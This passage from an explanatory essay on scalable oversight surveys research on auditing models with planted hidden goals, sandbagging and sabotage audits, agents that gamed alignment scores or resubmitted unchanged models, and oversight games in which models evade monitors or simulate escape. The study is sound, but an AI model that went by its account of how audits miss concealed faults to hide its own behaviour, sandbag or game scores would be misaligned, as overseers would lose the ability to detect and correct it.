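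Ordinary checks on unfamiliar questions may miss this kind of gaming. In the April experiment, some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on harder questions set aside for testing. The most common answer can still be right most of the time on harder problems. The researchers therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

People designed PGR and could recognise when an agent had raised it in the wrong way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect agents to eventually design such measures themselves. People may find flaws in those measures harder to spot, and any flaw they missed would affect all later research that optimised for the same score.

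### Which methods worked elsewhere

Luck and gaming don't explain the whole result, because the best method also worked on tasks the agents hadn't designed it for. Its PGR was 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was about twice the best that people had achieved. The researchers could adjust the method's settings for each task but not the method itself. The second method they tried reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the answers the large model gave before training, which were much less accurate for code.

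The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method estimates where the supervisor is likely to be wrong and corrects those labels using the large model's own preferences. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues it had scored 0.78 in the original test. On Sonnet 4 the gain was 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Sonnet 4's preferences between pairs of responses were too weak to correct much, perhaps because the researchers measured them only by asking for a single letter, A or B.

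The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results vanished in production. That is fair for this trial, but the trial tested only one method, with one simple way of reading the model's preferences, so it is weak evidence about other methods. The label-free method from 2025 did better at a similar scale. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used it to train a reward model and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model assigned the scores, so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy.

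### Where the right answers come in

To calculate PGR, researchers need correct answers for training the small model, finding the strong ceiling and scoring all three models. A developer whose system surpassed every expert would have the human labels and the trained system, but not the correct answers needed to calculate any of the three numbers in the formula.

Researchers also use known answers to choose a method. Burns and colleagues acknowledge checking their results against correct answers many times while developing their methods. They guarded against fitting those answers too closely by holding out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets during the project. This helps show that a method works on other questions with known answers, but a developer who had no known answers could not have chosen the method in the same way.

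Such a developer could still measure how often the system agrees with its supervisor. Suppose they agree on 80% of yes-or-no questions. On the other 20%, exactly one of them is right. The developer would not know the supervisor's accuracy either, but if it were 60% across all questions, the system's accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on who is right when they disagree. The same 80% agreement could therefore come from a system that has learned far more than its labels contained or from one that training has made much worse.

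Consistency checks would not show whether a model has generalized well, because a system that always predicts what its human raters would say could pass them. EleutherAI concludes that developers would have to verify good generalization with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that when developers train a model on easier tasks, they can't directly measure whether the skill carries over to a task they can't evaluate.

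Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on research questions whose answers were published too late for the model to have read them. The model would not have seen those particular answers, and researchers could still use them to score its work. The difficulty of the questions would still be limited to what people can answer and check.

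## How can alignment tests themselves be tested?

When an alignment test finds nothing wrong with a model, the developer can't tell whether the model is sound or the test is poor. Researchers don't know in advance what faults a real model has, but they can measure how often a test misses faults by planting them. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to testers who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the testers find it.

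### Hiding a fault for others to find

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and investigators try to find it. In an early example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They then trained it to conceal that goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal.

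Marks's team also introduced a way around such concealment. A chat model normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation. If testers have it write the user's next message instead, that message may reveal things the model has learned to hide when answering as the assistant.

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for a large sample. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played the same game. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The most important tools let the agents inspect the model's internal activity and search its training data, which a tester who can only chat with the model can't do. The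 researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

A game with one hidden goal can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 different faults in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For example, some invented citations about AI safety, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

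The researchers made four models with each fault. Two learned it from sample conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair was then given weaker training against confessing the fault, and the other was given stronger training that also penalised confessions directly.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could always chat with the model. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the fault, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

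| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
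| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best techniques were almost useless until a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. Without the helper, the agent often ignored its tools. The agent never had the model continue plain text in two thirds of the runs where it could have. The attempt to make models more honest backfired because they confessed to misconduct they hadn't learned, and the agent followed these false leads.

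Petri, the automated auditing tool, starts each conversation from a short written instruction, and a judge model scores the result. Most of the standard instructions concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which had little to do with many of the planted faults. Petri's transcripts still helped the agent find some faults. It noticed in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts that a model gave in to users who were wrong, compared with 17 without them. But it found a fault involving animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without.

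The way researchers planted and hid a fault affected the agent's success as much as the tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the fault from documents and had weaker training against confessing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned the fault from conversations and had stronger training against confessing it. On those models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

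### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a share f of models have a serious fault, and a test finds a share d of such faults without raising false alarms. The chance that a model has a fault even though the test found nothing is

f(1 − d) / (f(1 − d) + 1 − f)

If one model in five has a fault, this gives:

| Share of faults the test finds | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| No test | 20% |
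| 22% | 16% |
| 58% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

A test that performed as the agent did on the hardest AuditBench models would hardly change a developer's opinion of a model. Even the 58% in the table overstates how useful such a test would be, because the agent had ten guesses and a developer wouldn't know which one was right.

Repeating the test helps only if it misses faults at random. With a 22% detection rate and independent misses, five audits would find a fault 71% of the time. But an average rate can combine faults that a test nearly always finds with others it nearly always misses. On one AuditBench model, the agent that could only chat with the model found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Five more clean results from that agent would be almost no evidence that a model lacked this bias.

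Auditing games with few models also leave the detection rate very uncertain. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher ran a light version of Anthropic's usual audit on five models without knowing that three of them sabotaged the company's work. Using Petri, the researcher sorted all five correctly within two hours. But an audit that finds only 37% of such saboteurs would find three out of three about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. The result therefore shows, at best, that the true detection rate for saboteurs like these is probably above 37%.

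These saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did, and Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of them. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it disappeared in the averages over about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the conversations Petri had scored as most worrying.

### When testers accuse sound models

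Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often testers would accuse a sound one. UK AISI included sound models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Testers examined two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests, and three sound models, some with harmless oddities such as using too many double negatives. After 160 hours of combined work, the testers had accused all three sound models and missed one of the sandbaggers, so they were right about one of the five. In a further 80 hours they could also train the models, and they got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

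Training on a single correct example from the test was enough to restore a sandbagging model to full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. A developer could therefore remove sandbagging this way without being able to tell which models had been doing it.

As with AI critics, false alarms matter most when real faults are rare. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could spot sabotage in safety research, including the kind that produces alignment tests. A human expert carried out ten projects honestly and also produced 12 sabotaged versions. Auditors had 90 minutes, a full record of the work and help from AI for each version they examined. They fully identified a planted flaw 17% of the time, and nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws. Claude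 Fable 5.1, which could not run experiments, fully identified 32%.

Auditors also stated how likely they thought sabotage was. A cut-off of 54% would have flagged 51% of audits of sabotaged work and 31% of audits of honest work. If the same rates held for 10,000 projects of which 100 were sabotaged, auditors would flag 51 sabotaged projects and 3,069 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged projects would be sabotaged.

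### Whether planted faults are like real ones

Detection rates for planted faults are a poor guide to real models if the planted faults are unusually easy to find. Training a model on a single narrow subject can leave a trace unrelated to its behavior. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models trained this way. They compared each model's internal activity on unrelated text with that of the same model before the narrow training. The difference often revealed the training subject. For example, the difference after training on risky financial advice yielded words such as "stocks" and "investments".

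An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and more than 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace. A fault that develops during ordinary training, which includes millions of examples on many subjects, may not leave such a trace.

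A planted fault can also be harder to find than one that arises on its own. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided on its own to hide its abilities might reveal this in its chain of thought. Nobody knows which kind of planted fault most resembles the faults of future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying every tool on models trained in many different ways.

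Researchers can also check a tool against faults that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use the idea that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. They train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small share of its adjustable parameters change. They then calculate

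recovered share = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after unrestricted training

They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it could not have. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the parameters could change, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours, which matches the search.

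The agreement is encouraging, but the search may have missed something. The method also needs examples of the behaviour, so a tester has to suspect a fault before looking for it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### When the tests become the target

Developers also use alignment tests to decide which training methods work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes giving AI agents this job. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten kinds of alignment failure. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open-weight model, and tried each for about half an hour on a single chip.

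Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the agents had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on the n benchmarks, which is the nth root of their product. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that does nothing for one benchmark scores zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest ones.

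| Alignment failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions planted in documents | 79% |
| Giving in to prompts designed to defeat safety training | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Unsupported claims | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 26% |

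The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

### Whether better scores mean better alignment

A score can rise because the model behaves better or because it has learned the peculiarities of the test. Chen and colleagues found that agents working on only one benchmark produced methods that did not carry over to others.

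With several benchmarks, the best methods carried over to new tests and larger models. For all ten failures, they improved results on an extra benchmark that the agents had never seen. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, up to 14 billion parameters. Scores from Petri, which generated its own test conversations, improved on almost every failure too. This is good evidence that the agents did more than memorise their targets.

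The result is weaker evidence of better alignment in general, because the researchers chose extra benchmarks that tested the same cause of failure as the originals. For example, the deception benchmarks test whether a model under pressure will say something it knows to be false. A model that lies because someone instructs it to has a different problem, which the same training might not fix. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning.

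The methods may also have done harm that was too small for the tests to detect. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but with so few questions they could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 percentage points or more in instruction-following scores. These scores fell for all ten reported methods, and five of them fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

Agents may also try to raise a score dishonestly, as they did in April's weak-to-strong experiment. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

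In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time the agent was trying to improve the Petri results themselves, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

Petri's conversations can be easy to tell from real ones, so a model can also do well by recognizing the test, without being better aligned. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored how hard Petri's coding audits were to distinguish from real use. Giving Petri real instructions, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, so the artificial setting had probably not been hiding much cheating.

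Researchers could help settle whether better scores mean better alignment by planting a hidden fault in a model, letting the agents improve the model's scores, and then checking whether the fault was still there. If it survived while the scores rose, the agents would have made the model look safer without removing the fault.

### An AI that answers questions about other models

Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI models behave, wants to train an AI to answer questions about a particular model, such as whether that model has a goal it wouldn't disclose. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) sets out the plan. The AI would turn each question into a short program that runs an experiment on the model.

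For example, to study when a model sandbags, the program would generate a batch of tasks and give each to the model twice, once with and once without a label saying it is a safety evaluation. Another model would rate the skill of the answers from 0 to 10. If the average was more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program would count this as sandbagging. The assistant would predict which kinds of task produce such a drop.

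The assistant would learn this from the results of real experiments, not from human judgements about whether a model is aligned. Transluce plans to have an AI write about 100,000 programs based on published research and run each on about 10,000 different inputs, for a billion examples in all. Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, because each result comes from running the program.

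The assistant would return the program, an explanation of why the program fits the question, the inputs it proposes and a record of what happened. Users could then run the program to check the result rather than take the answer on trust.

Transluce also says in advance what should happen at each stage if the plan is working. Small versions should first learn single tasks, such as finding prompts that trigger a given behaviour. Larger ones should then benefit from training on about 100 tasks at once, and later beat simple methods on a task without extra training for it. Running the code should confirm most of the finished assistant's answers, and human evaluators should rate most of its programs as accurate versions of the questions.

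These checks are much better at confirming a fault than at ruling one out. When the assistant names a kind of task on which a model sandbags, anyone can run the experiment to check. But if it finds none, the model may be sound or the assistant may have looked in the wrong place. The program could also measure the wrong thing, since a language model does the rating and someone chose the 1.5-point threshold. An assistant could meet the standard of "most" even if 40% of its programs tested something other than what the user asked. Researchers could measure how often the assistant misses real problems by asking it about models with planted faults, including kinds absent from its training.

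## Would success in these tests carry over to superhuman systems?

Tests that use planted faults, hidden exam answers or expert scores can measure an oversight method only on models that somebody can still check. Relying on the method for a superhuman system means extrapolating from those results. In 2021, Cotra thought a short extrapolation would probably work. Suppose a method helps overseers of many skill levels get good work out of more capable models, in many subjects, without help from the experts who score the results. Cotra saw no particular reason for it to stop working when models went from slightly less capable than the best people to slightly more capable.

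The argument is plausible because there is no obvious reason for such a method to start failing when systems surpass the best human. Reference answers become unavailable at that point, but the method never used them. Chess programs improved steadily from novice to superhuman, gaining roughly 400 points a decade on the standard rating scale from the 1960s to the 2020s, with no break when they passed the best players. But a chess game has a clear winner however strong the players are, while an overseer has to judge the work.

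Cotra's premise also covers only a small step past the best human. To go further, developers would have to repeat the step many times, with a stronger overseer each time.

### How success changes with the ability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied both the single step and its repetition. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an evader, a model that tries to get past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If O is the overseer's rating and E is the evader's, then

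chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − O) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins 50% of the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, 9% when it is 400 points behind, and 1% when it is 800 points behind.

Language models played four games in both roles. In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In the debate game, a judge decides between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program, and in Wargames, it tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping from the company that built it. The researchers then compared each model's ratings in these games with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

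General ability helped some roles more than others. In debate, it improved the performance of judges but not debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped evaders much more than overseers, who improved very little.

Such differences matter even if the ability gap stays the same. Suppose an overseer gains half a point of skill for each point of general ability, and an evader gains a whole point. If the overseer starts 400 rating points ahead, it wins 91% of games. After both models gain 400 points of general ability, the overseer's lead falls to 200 points and it wins 76%, and after another 400 the two are level.

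Cotra's condition is therefore too weak. A method may work at several levels of skill but get worse from one level to the next, so researchers also have to check the trend. If the decline is gradual, they can see it well before models surpass people.

Even a clear trend can mislead. In Backdoor Code, more capable evaders did better because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they disguised it better. Once almost every attempt works, that source of improvement runs out and the trend may flatten. The trend may also steepen if a later model learns to disguise its code.

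### When each system oversees the next

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. If each of five steps has a 90% chance and failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.9^5 ≈ 59%

For a five-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time. Engels and colleagues point to the standards for other dangerous technologies, such as the American requirement that nuclear reactors have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. If the chain's total chance of failure had to stay below 1 in 10,000, each step could fail only about once in 50,000 attempts.

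Smaller steps narrow the gap at each one but add more steps that can go wrong. Whether this helps depends on the overseer's head start, which is how far an overseer's rating exceeds that of an evader with the same general ability. If both sides gain a point of skill for each point of general ability, the formula gives these chances of bridging a total gap of 400 points:

| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
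|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If an oversight method gives the overseer no advantage, the overseer has only an even chance against a model of equal ability and worse odds against a stronger one, so adding steps makes the result worse. Nesting can therefore improve the result only when the method already favours the overseer.

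For their own games, Engels and colleagues calculate that nested oversight across a gap of 400 points would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further for stronger systems.

These figures are not forecasts. The researchers told the models to evade oversight, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. A developer could also choose a method that gives the overseer a larger head start.

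In another respect, the calculation is optimistic. It treats winning a game as enough to turn an untrusted model into a trusted overseer, but catching the killer in Mafia doesn't make the killer honest. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has warned that developers might reliably detect misaligned models but have no good way to fix them. A model trained until the detector stopped flagging it might only have learned to avoid detection.

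### Errors that models share

The 59% figure also depends on the steps failing independently. If a single flaw in the method ruined either all five steps or none, the chain would succeed 90% of the time. Shared errors do more harm when several models check the same work, because an extra checker is useful only if it catches errors the others miss.

Suppose three models each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of faults will get past all three. But if half of each model's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5% of faults will get past them all, which is 50 times as many, even though each model is as accurate as before.

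Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more models' mistakes overlap than would be expected from their accuracy alone. AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. Weak-to-strong training worked better when the supervisor and the stronger model knew different things. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

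This trend is a problem for any plan that replaces human overseers with ever better models. Each new overseer may be more accurate than the last but still accept the same false belief, so all of them may miss the same error. Shi and colleagues compared people's errors with those of two models and found that people add some independence, but this helps only while people are right often enough on the questions the models get wrong.

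### Whether any method will pass the tests

Cotra's argument assumes that a method has already succeeded. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that researchers will find one without new ideas. He compared the overseer to a business owner who hires a lawyer, and he expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually get a much better contract. A product designer who can't program has the same difficulty when working with a software engineer.

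One reason is that an overseer may not know what to ask. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone has an AI design a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether the design would also make it easy to build a bomb. The AI could answer every question honestly and the result could still be a disaster.

The sandwiching experiments of 2025 give this objection some support, since people who questioned a model did no better than the model alone. But a client can also hire a second lawyer to criticize the first one's draft, and debate works in roughly the same way. An opponent can raise the question about the bomb, just as one debater brought up the passport in the holiday example. Wentworth's comparison is therefore stronger evidence against plain questioning than against oversight methods in general.

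### What else might change

Yudkowsky commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal in 2021 and thought such experiments could be useful. But he rejected the premise that nothing important except ability would change afterwards. He wanted researchers to list the conditions in their experiment that might have been necessary for its success.

Success in these tests may depend on conditions that would not hold for a superhuman system. The tested model may not have been able to understand human psychology in detail, and the researchers may have trained it only lightly to produce answers that people accept. The test may also have used the same kind of situations as the training, whereas a much more capable system could change its surroundings and so face new kinds of situations. Finally, the model may not have known that experts would check its answers.

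The method's success could depend on any of these. For example, rejecting inconsistent answers works only if the model can't predict which inconsistencies people will notice. If it can, it only needs to avoid those, and the procedure will start making bad advice look reliable instead of exposing it.

At least one of the conditions is already in doubt, because recent models often recognise when they are being tested and so may also guess that somebody will check their answers.

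Other conditions might last longer if models improved unevenly. Yudkowsky said developers would want a system with superhuman engineering skill and a poor understanding of people, if that is possible. Cotra agreed that this could be very valuable, because developers could use the system to reduce the danger from other AI projects without first learning to supervise something superhuman at everything. Language models seem unlikely to develop this way by default, since they learn so much from what people write.

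Hubinger, who then worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried more about deception than ability. Hubinger thought that the training process, which only reinforces whatever scores well, would rarely fool a good overseer, but that a model trying to deceive the overseer would be much more dangerous. On this view, a method's success with an honest but unreliable model is weak evidence of how it would work with a deceptive one. Hubinger hoped that tools for seeing inside models would help developers avoid producing a deceptive model.

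### Whether models have reached the hard part

By November 2025 Hubinger considered most current models fairly well aligned, but *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that this offers only limited reassurance. Researchers could easily confirm the misbehaviour they had found so far, because models wrote down their bad reasoning or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. More capable models may hide their misbehaviour better.

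Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. These tasks reward a model for gaining money and influence, and a model that learns to pursue such goals over a long period has a reason to appear aligned in the meantime. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance of a catastrophic problem from this kind of training. Developers had done little such training by late 2025, so the good behaviour of existing models was weak evidence about its effects.

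Jan Leike, who proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018, holds a similar view. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Neither Leike nor Hubinger thinks current tests already include the difficult part, which leaves open whether existing methods will work when it comes.

It may already have come in some areas, as Moshkovitz's trouble with an AI proof in her own field suggests.

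When people can no longer check a model's behaviour, they have to trust the procedure that trained it. Hubinger expects the best evidence for such a procedure to come from trying it beforehand on models with deliberately created faults. The question of carry-over remains, because those faults would have to resemble the faults of a much more capable model. Hubinger also hopes to read models' internal activity. A more capable model can be better at faking good behaviour in a test, but it may be no better at avoiding thoughts about the test.

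### Using each aligned model to align the next

A critic of Hubinger's essay rejects the premise that developers will face one large leap with a single chance to get it right. An aligned model could help developers align a slightly more capable successor, which could then help with the next. The successor would be less capable than its overseer for most of its training, so developers could establish good values early and then preserve them. The critic compares this process to mathematical induction, with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model the critic considers already well aligned, as the first case.

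The critic cites the 2022 sandwiching experiment as evidence that each case leads to the next, but its participants didn't train a model, let alone one that went on to supervise another. Weak-to-strong training is a closer test, and plain training did badly on its reward modelling task.

Hubinger agrees that this is the main plan and thinks it has a reasonable chance of working. One concern is that developers will use each model to help build its successor. Even a misaligned model too weak to take over could then pass its aims to its successor, leaving a later model to take over. If nobody noticed, developers could not learn from the failure.

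Hubinger also expects the gap between successive models to widen, because AI progress is exponential. Another researcher objected that this depends on the unit of measurement. The length of task that models can complete grows exponentially, but the logarithm of that length and Elo-type scores both grow linearly. If each model were always 100 Elo points ahead of its predecessor, the predecessor's chance of beating it would stay the same from one generation to the next.

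The same researcher used an example to argue that longer tasks needn't widen the gap. Suppose a model completes one-hour tasks half the time. If someone splits a two-hour task into two one-hour parts, the model completes both parts 25% of the time, while a model with twice the time horizon completes the whole task 50% of the time. That difference is the same at each doubling. Hubinger replied that some tasks don't divide so neatly, and that the important example is overseeing a smarter system.

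None of these units measures oversight, so no choice of unit can settle this. Researchers would have to measure how well each model oversees its successor and whether the success rate holds from one generation to the next, which they can do only for questions with reference answers.

The plan also requires values to stay stable from one generation to the next. The critic says drift would change the conclusion, because a small departure from what people intended in each generation could add up to a large one, even if every step appeared successful.

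### Whether something breaks at human level

Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, has since left UK AISI and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving rejected the premise that methods should keep working smoothly past human level. He expects a "phase shift" because people will no longer understand the behaviour they are rewarding, and all the existing data come from before that point. He thinks AI companies' methods could still work, but sees no strong argument that they will.

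The interviewer, Tom Reed, pointed out that superhuman Go programs had caused no catastrophe. Irving answered that a program trained only against one weak opponent soon becomes a bad player, because it learns tricks that beat that opponent but fail against a strong one. An overseer whose ability never improves is like that weak opponent. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the mathematics model went wrong in much the same way when it learned to fool its judge.

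This is a good argument against keeping the same overseer as models get stronger, but it doesn't show that human level is special. A Go program can outgrow a weak opponent at any level, and a stronger opponent will correct its habits. But once a system reaches human level, people can no longer act as the stronger opponent, so they need an AI they trust to do it.

Irving also doubts that good behaviour will carry over to new tasks. Around 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without racist remarks. They later trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions properly, but it would write racist poems. Reed suggested that more capable models may generalise better. Irving accepts that this may be true but thinks AI companies rely on it too heavily. He had the same disagreement in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive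 of Anthropic, who expected good behaviour to carry over as models grew.

The history of debate research gives Cotra's side some support. Researchers discovered obfuscated arguments in experiments where people debated physics questions. Barnes had already found and fixed several other flaws in the rules, but couldn't fix this one. So a test with ordinary people exposed an obstacle that Irving now expects to matter for superintelligence.

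Current AI debates may be worse at exposing the problem of obfuscated arguments, because according to Irving the models' accuracy declines after a few exchanges. Irving has also written that oversight experiments since the original work have been too underpowered to detect the problem. If so, the absence of obfuscated arguments from their results is not evidence that the problem has gone away.

Irving is still far more hopeful than Yudkowsky. *Transcript*, by the forum user gustaf (2026), records their opening positions in a debate on scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions and anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Neither expects today's successes to carry over automatically, but they disagree about whether people could develop methods whose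 successes would.

Irving's hope rests partly on designing a fairer contest. In extracts published by Reed, he gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader could decide when to call a vote. Johnson watched senators come and go, then called the vote when enough of his opponents were out of the room. Irving argues that a rival with the same skill would have pointed this out, and the other senators would have changed the rule. Debate is an attempt to create such a rival. But a human judge might not understand a complaint about a superhuman argument, whereas the senators could easily understand one about the timing of a vote.

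Christiano, another of debate's inventors, recently joined OpenAI's board but gave his view as a private citizen in November 2026, as summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution while AI is improving very rapidly. Christiano sees roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down.

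Poor odds for each approach need not mean poor odds overall. If three approaches each had a 50% chance and failed independently, at least one would work with a probability of

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%

But approaches that all depend on someone recognising a bad answer would tend to fail together. Christiano rejects the premise that developers can simply keep using their current methods. The alternative requires people to tell a real solution from a convincing false one when an AI proposes it.

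### What a safety argument based on debate would need

A developer who relied on debate would have to defend such premises explicitly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, shows what this would involve. It imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, perhaps by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest, and keeps training it while it is in use. The argument rests on four claims:

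1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

Experiments can help most with the claim that the agent debates well, but even that claim is hard to establish. Training can reinforce only the moves a model tries, so a model that never tries the best ones, perhaps on purpose, won't learn them. The argument therefore needs a guarantee that the agent has explored enough. Researchers can look for this problem in debates where they know what good play looks like. But nobody knows how well a superhuman debater could play, so the results alone wouldn't reveal whether it was holding back.

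No current experiment can establish that winning a debate requires honesty when the question is beyond human ability. Researchers have no reference answers for such questions, so they need a theoretical reason to expect this. The main obstacle is obfuscated arguments, which prover-estimator debate overcomes only for claims with stable arguments. Irving adds that the first debater must also be able to answer questions about its own claims correctly. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers can't yet prove that oversight would work, even in a simplified mathematical model of superintelligence.

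Resolution plans to work on this with theory and with small experiments that recreate an obstacle superhuman systems are likely to meet. For instance, researchers could build long arguments with a flaw that they know about but neither debater can find, then test which forms of debate still lead the judge to the right answer. Such an experiment could rule out a bad method, but a method that succeeded would carry over to superhuman systems only if the real obstacle were like the artificial one.

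The argument also needs good human input, because people judge the small questions that a debate comes down to. When the answers are known, researchers can measure how often people get such questions wrong. But a superhuman debater might learn which questions people tend to get wrong and steer the debate towards them, so a low average error rate would be little protection. Researchers can't learn from today's debaters how well a much more capable one could do this.

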